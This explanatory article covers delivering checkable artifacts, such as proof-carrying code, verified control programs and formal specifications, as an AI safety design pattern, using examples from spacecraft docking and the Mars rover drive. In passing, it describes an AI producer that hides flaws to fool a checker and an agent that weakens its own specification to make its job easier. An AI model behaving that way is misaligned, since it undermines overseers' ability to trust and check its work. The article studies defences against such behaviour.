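# Delivering verifiable artifacts instead of direct actions as a design pattern for general AI

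## Acting, advising and handing over a checkable product

A general AI system can do many kinds of tasks, and people can use it in roughly three ways. They can let it act directly, for example by sending emails or turning a valve. They can ask it for advice and act themselves. Or they can have it make something, such as a computer program, a mathematical proof or the design of a machine part, which someone checks before anyone uses it.

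AI safety researchers care about handing over a checkable product because it lets people rely more on the check than on the AI. If the check is good, it matters much less whether the AI is competent, honest or understood by anyone. How much less depends on what the check covers, and for many kinds of work nobody knows how to build a good check.

### One docking, three ways

Suppose a user asks an AI to bring a supply craft from a kilometre away up to a space station. This manoeuvre, called a rendezvous, can go badly. In 2005, NASA's DART spacecraft ran out of propellant about 11 hours into a 24-hour mission to meet a satellite, then collided with the satellite while manoeuvring to leave (Chan and Mitra, 2017, *Verifying safety of an autonomous spacecraft rendezvous mission*).

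The AI could act directly by flying the craft itself, reading the sensors and firing the thrusters repeatedly until the craft arrives. *Autonomous Reasoning for Spacecraft Control* (Jain and Linares, 2026) describes a language model trained to produce the control sequences that turn a spacecraft, along with readable explanations of its decisions. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes a small neural network, trained only for this job, that pointed a real 4.2-kilogram satellite in flight. Once a second, the network set the torque on the satellite's three reaction wheels, which spin inside the craft to turn it. A separate program, the Safety Cage, compared the satellite's readings with fixed limits and switched the network off if they looked wrong.

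LeLaR does not quite fit any one of the three categories. Its network was also a finished file, which the team trained on the ground and uploaded. But it is closer to direct action, because the network itself issued every command and safety depended largely on a monitor that tracked the commands' effects as they happened.

The AI could instead tell a pilot what to do. The pilot can refuse an instruction that looks wrong, which is a safeguard as long as the pilot can recognize bad instructions. But the pilot may have only seconds to judge each one, and often no good way to check the reasons for it. A pilot who finds that the advice is nearly always right will probably stop examining it, and from then on the AI effectively controls the craft.

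The AI could instead write the guidance program, and engineers could check it before launch. The comparison comes from *Provably Safe AI*, a short talk by the MIT physicist Tegmark (2025). Tegmark says that if the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio worked out a new algorithm for flying a rocket to the space station, nobody would put Bengio on board to steer; instead, "we'll ask him to code it up" and then verify the code.

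Something close to this has already happened with docking, though with a weaker check than Tegmark has in mind. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (Jain and Linares, 2026) reverses the same two engineers' earlier arrangement. A language model works offline as a researcher. It reads the problem description and the history of past runs, proposes one change to a training script, runs it, and reads the result. This produces a small trained control policy, and only that policy is meant to fly. The model can change only a fixed set of training parameters and cannot edit the part of the script that contains the physics and the scoring.

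The engineers then retrain the best candidate with new random seeds to see whether its improvement exceeds the normal variation between runs, and undo the model's changes one at a time to find out which ones mattered. On the docking problem, the policy stayed out of the forbidden zone on every seed, while a random search over the same parameters found no usable policy. These results are good evidence about the runs the engineers made, but they don't prove how the policy would behave in other runs.

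### What goes into a check

Chan and Mitra's study gives real numbers for a check that goes further. Human engineers designed the study's guidance program, but the check doesn't depend on who designed it, so it illustrates equally well how to check an AI's work.

The *artifact* is the finished product that the AI hands over. Here it is a program that calculates the craft's thrust by multiplying its position and velocity by a fixed matrix. The program uses one matrix for distances between 100 metres and a kilometre and another for shorter distances.

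A *specification* is a precise statement of what the artifact must do or never do. The specification here limits thrust to 10 newtons in any one direction. Within 100 metres, the craft must stay inside a line-of-sight cone in front of the target and move no faster than 5 centimetres a second. If the power fails during the approach, the craft must drift without hitting the target.

A *world model* is a mathematical description of the surroundings in which the artifact will operate. For two craft close together, the target on a circular orbit and both in the same plane, a good approximation fits on one line:

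$$\ddot{x} = 3n^2x + 2n\dot{y} + \frac{F_x}{m}, \qquad \ddot{y} = -2n\dot{x} + \frac{F_y}{m}$$

Here *x* is the craft's height above the target, *y* is its distance ahead of the target along the orbit, *n* is the rate at which the target circles the Earth, *m* is the craft's mass and *F* is the thrust. One dot marks a velocity and two dots mark an acceleration.

The *checker*, or verifier, decides whether the artifact meets the specification in the modelled world. Chan and Mitra used two existing tools, SpaceEx and C2E2, and wrote a third. An ordinary simulation follows one flight, whereas these tools begin with a whole region of possible starting positions and speeds. They compute a larger region that contains every state the craft could reach from there, then test whether that region includes any forbidden state, so a single run covers infinitely many flights. Chan and Mitra needed this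 check because the method that produced the grids accounts for the limits only roughly and can yield a program that breaks them.

Chan and Mitra verified most versions of the problem this way, but left out the last ten metres. They could test for power failures only in windows of five minutes or less, because longer windows made the computed region too large for a proof.

A *certificate* is extra data, delivered with the artifact, that makes checking quick. For the guidance program, an AI might provide a formula for a safe region of positions and speeds, plus a proof that the program never steers the craft out of it. Finding such a proof can be very hard, but checking one usually takes little computation. Software that comes with its own proof is called proof-carrying code, an idea that goes back to George Necula's 1998 thesis.

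A *proof assistant* is software in which people or AIs write proofs and a small core program, the kernel, checks every step. In Lean, a widely used proof assistant, "this program never commands more than 10 newtons" could be stated as a theorem, and the kernel would reject any proof that had a gap.

The *trusted base* is everything that must be right for a passed check to be reliable. For the docking, it includes the checker, the compiler that turns the program into machine instructions, the flight computer, the thrusters and the equations above. It also includes simplifications that are easy to forget. Chan and Mitra treat the target as a point inside a box about a tenth of a metre in radius, but note that real targets range from about one metre to a hundred. A proof that a drifting craft misses the box therefore doesn't establish that it would miss a station.

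### Guaranteed-safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proposes a general approach to AI safety built from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. It calls an AI system guaranteed safe if the system comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, which the verifier produces by testing the system or its output against the specification, relative to the world model. The world model has to cover every future effect that bears on the specification, and where it can't be exact, it should err on the side of predicting too many possible outcomes. The specification should encode how much risk a society accepts, ideally after public deliberation.

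A guarantee of this kind may be a proof or a bound on a probability. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 (no quantitative guarantee) through various kinds of testing to 10 (a proof short enough for people to read), and argue that strong guarantees need level 8 or above. The seed-by-seed audit of the docking policy is a form of testing and ranks well below that. The region-computing tools rank near the top because they aim to show that a violation is impossible, at least in the modelled world.

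The strength of the safety guarantee depends on how accurately the model matches the real world. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that the program is safe for *n* steps in the model. Then the program is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For an hour of flight at one command a second, a one-in-ten-thousand chance of error per step lowers the guaranteed probability of safety to about 70 percent. The true probability could be far higher, because most modelling errors don't end in collisions, but the proof alone can't establish that.

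This framework covers more than handing over a checked product. Its central requirement is that an AI's output pass the verifier before it affects the world, and that output could be a single action. In a guaranteed-safe docking, the AI might therefore pilot the spacecraft while a gatekeeper approves or blocks each thruster burn. The framework accepts checks made while a system runs as well as checks made beforehand. It also allows approval for a limited period, after which the system must pass again or shut down.

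An artifact is checked once, before use, and the check covers everything the program could do in the modelled world. The pattern's main advantage is that it allows more time for checking. A gatekeeper for a craft that takes a command every second has less than a second per verdict, whereas engineers can spend months checking a program before launch and send it back if it fails. A gatekeeper that blocks a burn also needs a safe alternative for a moving spacecraft. Switching off was acceptable for LeLaR because a small satellite alone in its orbit can idle. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a self-driving car can't simply switch off its controller in traffic, and a craft approaching a station can't either unless someone has shown in advance that it can drift safely. The docking specification includes the power-failure clause for this reason.

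The drawback is that a program fixed before launch depends on the modellers' assumptions about the world. A checker that runs during operation can at least detect when the model is wrong, and Dalrymple and colleagues want such monitoring in any case. They only briefly mention replacing neural networks with ordinary, formally verifiable software, as a "complementary approach" for whole systems or their most important modules.

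Some people who sympathise with the research don't accept its name. One commenter on Goldhaber and Omohundro's essay *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects* (2024) turned down an offer to co-author the framework paper, arguing that safety belongs to a whole system, including the people and institutions around it, so no proof about a component guarantees it. As an exercise, they propose writing a world model and a safety specification for a biology lab that would block dangerous outcomes without also blocking valuable research. The objection is much stronger for the lab than for the docking, where a few numbers and two equations capture most of what people care about.

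### Keeping the network on the ground

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) gives the fullest statement of the complementary route. It proposes using powerful AI to discover algorithms and knowledge, then having AI write them up as proof-carrying code. This code would be deployed in place of the neural network, on hardware and operating systems built to run only code whose proof meets a specification suited to the risk.

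Tegmark and Omohundro's argument starts with why neural networks learn well. Training a network means adjusting millions or billions of numbers, and because its output varies smoothly with those numbers, calculus shows which way to adjust them at each step. Nobody can search ordinary programs this way, since changing one character usually just breaks the program. But this advantage applies only during training. A trained network is one of many ways to run a computation in parallel, and they expect conventional code that copies its function to run about as well. They write, "The black box helps for learning, not for execution." They also think a network's insides are far too messy to verify directly, which gives them a reason to want the code.

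Tegmark and Omohundro let the AI write both the code and the proof but never the checker, which can be tiny. They cite a 300-line Python checker for the proof language MetaMath. People then need to understand the checker and the specification but don't have to read the proof. Jain and Linares followed the same rule with their docking policy by putting the scoring out of the language model's reach.

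The weakest part of the argument is the claim that a good algorithm will still work well once it is extracted from the network. In support, Tegmark and Omohundro note that networks do worse than older methods on basic tasks such as interpolating between points in a few dimensions. But these tasks are very different from translation or conversation, where they acknowledge that trained networks outperform anything people know how to code. They describe two ways to extract the knowledge. A model could write down what it knows, as a physicist writes down a law of motion, or a second AI could analyze the first one's network and turn what it finds into code. The first way worries them because a model may need human-level general intelligence to put all its know-how into code, in which case the method would arrive only after the systems it was meant to make safe.

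In a later talk, Tegmark offers a more hopeful conjecture, that the share of a network's knowledge that can be extracted grows with its intelligence. He observes that cats can't code, while people can turn a modest fraction of what they know into programs, so a system near superintelligence might export a great deal of its knowledge. If this holds, the most capable systems would be the easiest to replace with verified code. The evidence is thin, though, because it compares only cats and people, and even people can't write down most of what they know. The success rates in the same talk measure how often a model can write a verified program for a given specification, which is a different skill from extracting what a network has already learned.

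Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding one part of the proposal, although the conjecture is unsettled, through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple led until recently. In November 2025, according to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme stopped investing in specialised AI systems because mainstream models were improving so fast, and turned to the mathematical toolkit that such models could use. Its aim, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*, is to let fleets of AI agents produce "formally verified artifacts" at speed and scale.

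### Somebody still has to use it

A verified guidance program does nothing until someone loads it and launches the vehicle. The first AI-planned drives on Mars, in December 2025, are an example of this step. Signals take around twenty minutes to reach the rover, so nobody on Earth can steer it live, and its operators have always sent a finished plan. This time Anthropic's model Claude wrote the plan, as commands in the rover's markup language. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover and verified more than 500,000 variables before sending them, according to NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026).

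The rover's drivers also read Claude's plan before sending it. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that ground-level photographs, which Claude had not seen, showed the drivers sand ripples beside a narrow corridor more clearly, and that they divided the route more finely there. The rover covered 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second.

The pattern therefore shifts the action partly to whoever approves the artifact and partly to the artifact itself once it runs. People disagree about whether an AI confined to making products stays a mere tool, but the products certainly act. The Mars engineers approved one route at a time and saw the result before they approved the next, whereas approval of a docking program covers every thruster firing on every flight until somebody withdraws it.

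## Why checking can be easier than producing

For many tasks, finding a good answer takes far more work than checking one. This lets a person, or a very small program, check the work of a much more capable AI system. The difference in effort is very large for some tasks, but for others it disappears or reverses.

### Two tables and a list of quarrels

Suppose a host wants to seat guests at two tables so that nobody sits with someone they have quarrelled with. Mathematicians would draw this as a graph, with a dot for each guest and a line between each pair who have quarrelled. A seating plan then gives each dot one of two colours, one for each table, so that every line joins dots of different colours.

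A program can solve this by seating one guest at the red table, everyone that guest has quarrelled with at the green table, everyone those guests have quarrelled with at the red table, and so on. If two guests who have quarrelled end up at the same table, the program traces the chain of quarrels that led to each one's seat, back to the nearest guest the two chains share. The two chains plus the pair's own quarrel form a loop with an odd number of quarrels.

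An ordinary program would only answer yes or no. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) recommends programs that also return evidence, which here is either the seating plan or the odd loop. The host can check a plan by going through the list of quarrels once. To check a loop, the host follows it from guest to guest. Neighbours in the loop must sit at different tables, so after an odd number of steps the first guest would have to be at both tables.

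The host doesn't need to know how the program works, or even that an odd loop always exists when no plan is possible. If the program has a bug, either the evidence fails the check and the host rejects the answer, or the evidence passes and the answer is right despite the bug.

Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher came to this view after a bug in LEDA, their software library. LEDA could test whether a graph is planar, meaning it can be drawn with no lines crossing. In 1993 a researcher sent them a graph that the program had classified as non-planar, along with a drawing of it that had no crossings. It took them days to find the mistake, although the algorithm they had implemented was well known to be correct. They then changed the test to return evidence for both answers. It returns a layout if the graph is planar, and otherwise a piece of the graph that can't be drawn without crossings, such as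 five dots all joined to one another.

McConnell and colleagues count more than 100 certifying algorithms, but producing the evidence can require much more computation. Certifying planarity takes two to ten times as long as testing it without a certificate. For checking whether a graph stays connected when any two vertices are removed, the best certifying algorithm they knew of was much slower on large graphs than the best ordinary one.

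### Certificates and the class NP

In general, a problem *x* gets an answer *y* and a certificate *w*, and a fast checker *V* reads all three. The checker must satisfy

$$V(x, y, w) = \text{accept} \;\Longrightarrow\; y \text{ is a correct answer to } x$$

This property, called soundness, has to hold for every *w*, including one designed to mislead. It allows the checker to reject a correct answer that comes with a bad certificate, which wastes time but does no other harm.

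McConnell and colleagues add that it should be easy to understand why the certificate proves the answer. A complete log of the program's computation would be easy to check line by line, but it would prove the answer only if the program were correct, which is in doubt.

NP is the class of yes-or-no questions in which every "yes" has a reasonably short certificate that a computer can check quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Seating guests at three tables belongs to this class. Checking a three-table plan is as easy as checking a two-table one, but nobody knows a method that finds a three-table plan quickly in every case, and there are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ ways to seat 100 guests at three tables. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists. This would follow from the unproved conjecture that P, the class of questions a computer can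 answer quickly, is smaller than NP.

A problem in NP is guaranteed to have short certificates only for "yes" answers. If no three-table plan exists, there is no known type of short certificate that would always prove it. This matters for artifacts because people often want to know that something is absent, such as a bug or an unsafe flight.

Whether a statement has a formal proof of at most a million symbols is again a question about whether something exists, with the proof as the certificate. A single proof can therefore establish that a program is safe on every one of infinitely many runs. A counterexample can likewise certify that a statement is false. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trains models to produce counterexamples, which a small program written for each theorem then checks. Because another AI model wrote these checkers, one of the researchers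 independently judged 177 of the trained models' outputs and traced no error to a faulty checker.

### Proof-carrying code, step by step

Necula and Lee (1996) tried proof-carrying code on packet filters in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*. Packet filters are small programs that look at each message arriving from a network and decide whether to pass it to an application. These filters run fastest inside the operating system's protected memory, where a bad program could do great damage.

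The operating system's designer first publishes a safety policy written as logical rules. Under this policy, a packet filter may read the message and a small scratch area, but may write only to the scratch area. It may only jump forward in its own code, so it always finishes, and it must not modify certain processor registers. The policy also states what the filter can assume when it starts, such as that the message is at least 64 bytes long.

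The producer then writes the filter and runs a tool that works backwards through the filter's instructions to build one long logical formula. If the formula is true, the filter can't break the policy. The producer proves the formula and attaches the proof to the code.

The operating system rebuilds the formula from the code it received, rather than relying on the producer's copy, and checks that the attached proof proves exactly that formula. If someone has altered the code, the proof will normally no longer match the formula. Altered code passes only if it still obeys the policy. After a successful check, the filter can run at full speed any number of times.

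Necula and Lee's theorem prover took about 5 to 10 seconds to find a proof when it needed no human help, while checking the proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds. The proof checker was about five pages of code. Their network filters ran roughly ten times faster than standard ones, which an interpreter checks at every step. For one filter, the time saved made up for the time spent on the check after about 1,200 messages, or a little over a second of traffic on their network.

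These filters had only 8 to 47 instructions and no loops. Proving something about a loop requires an invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass, and finding one can be hard. In *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), Necula doubted that proving finished programs would work for software of realistic size, and hoped that compilers could build the proof while translating the code. But the method leaves all the hard work with the producer, who has to do it only once and can use any tool.

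### Why Rice's theorem doesn't block this

Rice's theorem, a 1953 result, seems to rule out any such check. For any property of what programs do when they run, no program can correctly decide for every possible program whether it has that property, unless all programs have it or none do.

Memory safety has the same problem. Suppose a tool could always determine whether a program ever writes to forbidden memory. We could take any program, isolate it so that it can't write to that memory itself, and add an instruction at the end that does. The combined program would write to forbidden memory exactly when the original program finishes. The tool could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

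The checker for proof-carrying code avoids this because it solves a much easier problem, determining whether a given proof shows that a given program obeys the policy. Proofs are finite, so the checker can go through every step and always either accept or reject the proof.

But the checker also rejects some safe programs. For most of these, nobody has found a proof yet. For others, no proof exists in the policy's logic. Such programs must exist, because otherwise a computer could decide whether any program is safe by searching through all possible proofs while also running the program on one input after another to look for a violation, which is impossible in general.

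When a program's safety is hard to prove, the producer can usually get around this by changing the program. Necula suggests adding a test before an awkward memory access, which slows the program slightly but makes the proof much easier. An AI that works this way therefore has to write programs it can prove safe, which are only some of the safe programs.

### Models that prove their answers

A certificate is a single message, but a checker can learn more by asking questions. For example, a colour-blind person can test a friend's claim that two pens are different colours by hiding them, swapping them or not at random, showing them again and asking whether they were swapped. If the pens were identical, the friend could only guess, and would be right twenty times in a row about once in a million attempts.

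Computer scientists call this an interactive proof between a prover and a verifier. *iSMC* (2026) builds one into a model checker, a tool that tests whether a design can ever reach a forbidden state. Interactive proofs exist for every yes-or-no question that a computer can settle with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. These questions include all of NP and probably many more.

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train a model to act as a prover, which gives an answer and then has to convince a hand-coded verifier that it is correct. In one training method, the model learns to imitate records of exchanges in which the verifier accepted. In the other, it makes its own attempts and learns only from those the verifier accepts, so it has to succeed sometimes before it can improve.

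The verifier is sound in the worst case, meaning that for any question it accepts a wrong answer with probability at most *s*, even if the prover has unlimited computing power and full information about how the verifier works. The model's success is measured only on average. If it convinces the verifier on a fraction β of typical questions, then at least a fraction β − *s* of its answers are correct, but it may fail to prove any particular answer.

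Their experiment used the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers up to 10,000. The greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 is 21, and the proof is the pair −3 and 7, because −3 × 1071 + 7 × 462 = 21. Any number that divides both 1071 and 462 must also divide 21, so no common divisor can be larger. The verifier does this arithmetic and confirms that 21 divides both numbers. It can never accept a wrong answer, so *s* is zero. Amit and colleagues trained small models of 6.3 million parameters and tested them on 1,000 new pairs:

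| Training | Correct answers | Correct answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | not applicable |
| Accepted proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Accepted proofs, then learning from the verifier | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Accepted proofs with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

With the weakest training, more than a third of the answers were right but unproved, so a user who accepted only proved answers would have rejected them. Showing models the intermediate steps of the calculation closed most of the gap between right answers and proved ones. These models even proved some answers that needed more steps than their training examples showed.

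The demonstration is modest, since any computer can find a greatest common divisor without a neural network, the proof was a single message with no questions from the verifier, and each new kind of task needs its own verifier and trained model. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) describes a complementary approach in which a model's owner proves a statistical claim about the model's performance in an evaluation.

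### Does the advantage hold in general?

Some alignment researchers rely on a broader claim, that people can usually judge work more easily than they can do it, even without a certificate. Jan Leike makes this claim in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, which defends OpenAI's plan to have AI do much of the research on AI safety. Leike notes that spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play, and buyers can compare phones they could never build. Leike also cites NeurIPS, a large AI conference, where a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review, yet separate committees agree on 77 percent of decisions. In an 80,000 Hours interview, Leike says evaluation is easier "for a lot of tasks that we care about".

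Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* compares how hard tasks are to check with how hard they are to do. A sudoku is much easier to check than to solve, while adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and testing whether a diet of bison and broccoli is healthy would take years. Wei adds that preparation can make checking easier, for example by writing an answer key for an exam or a good set of tests for a program. Wei predicts that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to check, because a quick, reliable check provides a training signal.

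I'd put less weight on the conference figures than Leike does.

 

The conference rejects most submissions, so two committees deciding at random would also agree more than half the time. Even when two committees agree, both can be wrong.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, denies that checking is easier in general. Wentworth notes, for example, that writing a program that finishes is trivial, but no method can tell for every program whether it will finish. Wentworth accepts that checking is easier than solving for problems whose solutions are easy to check, but considers that a much less impressive claim. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* explains Wentworth's disagreement on this point with Paul Christiano, who is more optimistic about delegating work to AI. It uses the example of ordinary household goods, which can have flaws that no buyer thinks to look for.

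Optimists reply that a customer doesn't have to judge every possible program. If it isn't clear that a program finishes, the customer can send it back and ask for a clearer one. Wentworth answers that this works for borderline cases but not against a producer who is looking for something that will fool the customer.

The optimists also point out that a second AI can search for flaws, so people only have to confirm the ones it finds. For example, entries in a contest for harmful code that looks innocent are fairly easy to recognize once someone explains the trick. But confirming one flaw doesn't show that there are no others, and Wentworth notes that people would rarely notice tricks that nobody can explain to them.

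The two sides' examples mostly involve different kinds of claim. A checker can look directly at a sudoku solution, a football score or a phone's battery life. Calling software secure or a refrigerator harmless means claiming that nothing is wrong anywhere, and the producer may be hiding something. Leike accepts much of this, granting that inputs designed to deceive may be much harder to judge, and that when reviewers can't safely run a piece of code, rewriting it may be easier than finding a hidden flaw in it.

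Proof-carrying code handles the harder kind of claim by requiring the producer to supply something a checker can inspect directly. It doesn't help when the checker is a person reading an argument in ordinary language. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) studies that case and treats the human reviewer as a fallible verifier. Most earlier work either uses checking to train a model or assumes the checker makes no mistakes.

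A proof also needs a precise statement to prove, and programmers often object that writing the statement takes as much work as writing the program. Whether that effort is worthwhile depends partly on how often people can reuse the statement. Necula and Lee wrote one policy for all four of their packet filters, and they could have used it for any number of others. Someone who wants a single app suited to their own taste would have to write a new statement for it, and may not know what they want until they see it.

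## Turning a request into a specification

People seldom ask for things precisely, so someone has to turn the request into a specification before a checker can be useful. An AI can draft it, but only the person who made the request knows what they meant, so they need a way to tell whether the draft is right.

### From a sentence to a statement

Suppose a user wants to look up numbers in a sorted list. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) uses this small task to explain what can go wrong in a specification. The task also works well for showing how to write one.

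The user first decides what product to ask for. The AI could look up one number and report its position, which the user could confirm at a glance. A user who expects thousands of lookups should ask for a program instead, because checking the program once covers all of them.

The next part of the specification is the precondition, which defines the allowed inputs. Here an input is a list of 1 to 200,000 whole numbers in ascending order, possibly with repeats, plus the number to look for. If the list is unsorted, the program may return anything.

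The postcondition states what every output must satisfy. The program must return the first position at which the number occurs, counting from zero, or −1 if the number isn't in the list.

The user may also want to prohibit some behavior, like reading memory beyond the end of the list or running forever. Some specifications, such as Necula and Lee's policy for packet filters, consist almost entirely of prohibitions. A filter could therefore obey that policy and still discard the wrong messages.

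Trying the draft on examples is an easy way to find mistakes. In the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, a lookup of 20 should return 1 and a lookup of 24 should return −1. The list 3, 2, 3 should fail the precondition.

Finally, a person reads the specification and approves it, and the AI that writes the program must not change it afterwards. Otherwise an agent that gets stuck could weaken the specification to make its job easier. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system that enforces this rule, and the team used it to verify code from the messaging app Signal. One agent writes specifications under human guidance, and a proof counts only if Lean's kernel checks it against the approved version.

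### Too loose or too strict

Agarwal and colleagues define a good specification by comparing two sets. Let $R_I$ (I for informal) contain every pair (*x*, *y*) where *x* is an input the user considers valid and *y* is an output they would accept for it. Let $R_F$ (F for formal) contain every pair that the written specification accepts. The specification is *sound* if it accepts nothing the user would reject, and *complete* if it accepts everything the user would accept:

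$$\text{sound: } R_F \subseteq R_I \qquad\qquad \text{complete: } R_I \subseteq R_F$$

A faithful specification is both, so the two sets are equal. Nobody can check this equality by computation alone, because $R_I$ exists only in the user's head.

Soundness here is a property of the specification, not the checker. A sound checker can still certify a program that does the wrong thing if the specification is unsound.

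The lookup task shows how. Write $a_i$ for the number at position *i*, *n* for the length of the list, *k* for the number to find and *p* for the program's answer. A hurried author might write this postcondition:

$$\big(p = -1 \text{ and } a_i \neq k \text{ for all } i\big) \quad \text{or} \quad \big(0 \le p < n \text{ and } a_p = k\big)$$

The specification looks right, but it doesn't require *p* to be the first position of *k*. It needs the condition that $a_i \neq k$ for every *i* before *p*. A textbook binary search starts in the middle of the list and keeps halving the part that could contain the number. When searching for 20 in the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, it returns position 2, counting from 0, but the user wanted position 1. A verifier could still correctly prove that this program meets the specification for every sorted list.

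Agarwal and colleagues give three other faulty versions. One has a postcondition that doesn't allow −1, so it rejects the right answer when the number isn't in the list. Another has a precondition that requires each number to be larger than the one before, which excludes lists with repeats. The last has a precondition that doesn't require the list to be sorted.

Mistakes in a precondition have the opposite effect from mistakes in a postcondition. If the precondition excludes repeats, a number's first position is its only position, so the faulty binary search passes even when the postcondition is perfect. This specification accepts no bad pairs, but it doesn't cover some lists the user cares about. If the precondition allows unsorted lists, the verifier will reject every binary search, even correct ones, because binary search doesn't work on unsorted lists.

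Even the faithful specification doesn't require speed, which many users would want, so a program that reads the list from beginning to end satisfies it.

### How much to write down

Writing a full logical specification is a lot of work for a small script. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) arranges the alternatives on a spectrum and illustrates them with a request to remove duplicates from a list of numbers. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one user might want 1, 2, 3, 4, while another might want 1, 3, 4, with both 2s gone. Language models typically write code for the first reading, and a user who wanted the second will see nothing odd in the code.

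The simplest specification is a test, which pairs one input with its expected output. A single test is enough to show which of the two readings the user has in mind. But tests catch errors only on inputs that somebody thought of.

Code contracts are conditions that the program checks each time it runs. For the second reading, Lahiri's contract requires the result to contain every number that occurs exactly once in the original list, and no others. A contract can catch an error on an input that nobody foresaw, but only when the program receives that input. In one experiment that Lahiri describes, language models wrote contracts for large Java projects with hundreds of known bugs, and the contracts caught one bug in eight.

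Lahiri's contract is itself slightly too loose. It accepts the output 1, 1, 3, 4, because every number in it occurs once in the original list and no such number is missing. It also accepts the right numbers in any order, which the user may or may not mind.

Logical contracts can use phrases such as "for every list", and a verifier checks them before the program runs. Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, and Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, both work this way. They catch every violation of the written conditions on every allowed input, but someone has to write precise conditions and find the proof.

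Special-purpose languages are at the far end. The user describes the product completely in a notation made for one kind of job, and a tool turns the description into code that provably matches it. Nobody writes a separate program that could depart from the description, but the description can still be wrong.

Lahiri treats these levels as complementary, since tests can expose a bad contract and a good contract can become part of a proof. Lahiri also uses "sound" and "complete" the other way round from Agarwal and colleagues, calling a specification sound if it rejects no correct program. This section uses Agarwal and colleagues' definitions.

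### How well AI writes specifications

*Verus-SpecGym* measures this on 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest website. An AI agent reads a problem in ordinary language and has to write a precondition and a postcondition in Verus. It gets Verus documentation, a worked example and three sample cases that its specification should accept, but none that it should reject. It has 75 minutes and $2.50 of computing per problem.

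Grading specifications is the hard part, because experts are expensive and another AI may miss the same mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues instead run each specification on known cases. Verus specifications are logical formulas that normally can't run, so the team extended a Verus feature that translates them into ordinary Rust code.

Some of the cases are the contests' official tests, which supply valid inputs with correct answers. Others come from "hacks", inputs that Codeforces contestants design to break a rival's program after it has passed the official tests. If the site rejects a hack as invalid, the precondition should reject it too. If the hack is valid and breaks the program, the postcondition should reject the program's wrong output for that input. A specification succeeds only if it gives the right verdict on every case, and an average problem has more than 200 cases.

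| Model | Specifications that passed every case |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.1% |
| Three open-weight models | 21.5% to 25.5% |

The open-weight models scored low partly because many of their specifications didn't compile. The stronger models more often wrote specifications that ran but meant the wrong thing. GPT-5.3 Codex scored 77 percent when Agarwal and colleagues tested only cases that a specification should accept, and 58 percent when they added cases that it should reject. So in nearly a fifth of the problems, the model's specification allowed all the right behaviour but also some wrong behaviour. An agent that tests its draft only on correct examples won't find this kind of mistake.

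Writing a correct program was often easier for GPT-5.3 Codex than specifying what the program should do. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems where each input has one right answer and the model had written a bad specification. It wrote a correct Python program for 153 of them.

The model also often failed to recognize errors in its own specifications. When Agarwal and colleagues gave it 191 that compiled but had failed at least one case, it approved 49 of them (26 percent).

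These scores are probably higher than they would be for everyday requests, because contest problems define their inputs and outputs with unusual precision. A specification can also pass every available case and still be wrong on another.

In *AUXSPEC*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in November on 300 problems from LeetCode, a site for programming practice, this time in Lean. Claude Opus 5 got 57.7 percent right on the first attempt, the most of any general model. The team then trained an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, raising its score from 4.5 to 65.7 percent. With four attempts per problem, the trained model was only slightly ahead of the best general model, Kimi K3, at 84.3 percent against 83.7. The two benchmarks use different languages and problems, so their scores don't show whether models improved between May and November.

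Training needs quick feedback, but the logical formulas in a Lean specification often can't run. Wang and colleagues therefore have the model write the postcondition in two forms, a logical one and one that can run on test cases. A proof that the two forms agree on every valid input means that test results for the runnable form also apply to the logical one. They also penalise postconditions that merely repeat an algorithm for solving the problem. A specification that copies the program's method also copies its mistakes, and the check no longer compares two separate descriptions.

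Wang and colleagues found errors in specifications that had already passed their automatic checks. They used AI to write 3,037 problems in their format and screened each one with tests and AI judges. When they tried to prove that the two forms of each postcondition agreed, they found errors in 31 problems. A human reviewer checked 300 of the problems and found errors in 21. Nine of the errors were misunderstandings of the problem that both forms shared, so the proof of agreement couldn't reveal them. Reviewers also checked 100 specifications that the trained models had written and the automatic checks had accepted, and confirmed 90 of them. All the errors they found were in the definition of a valid input.

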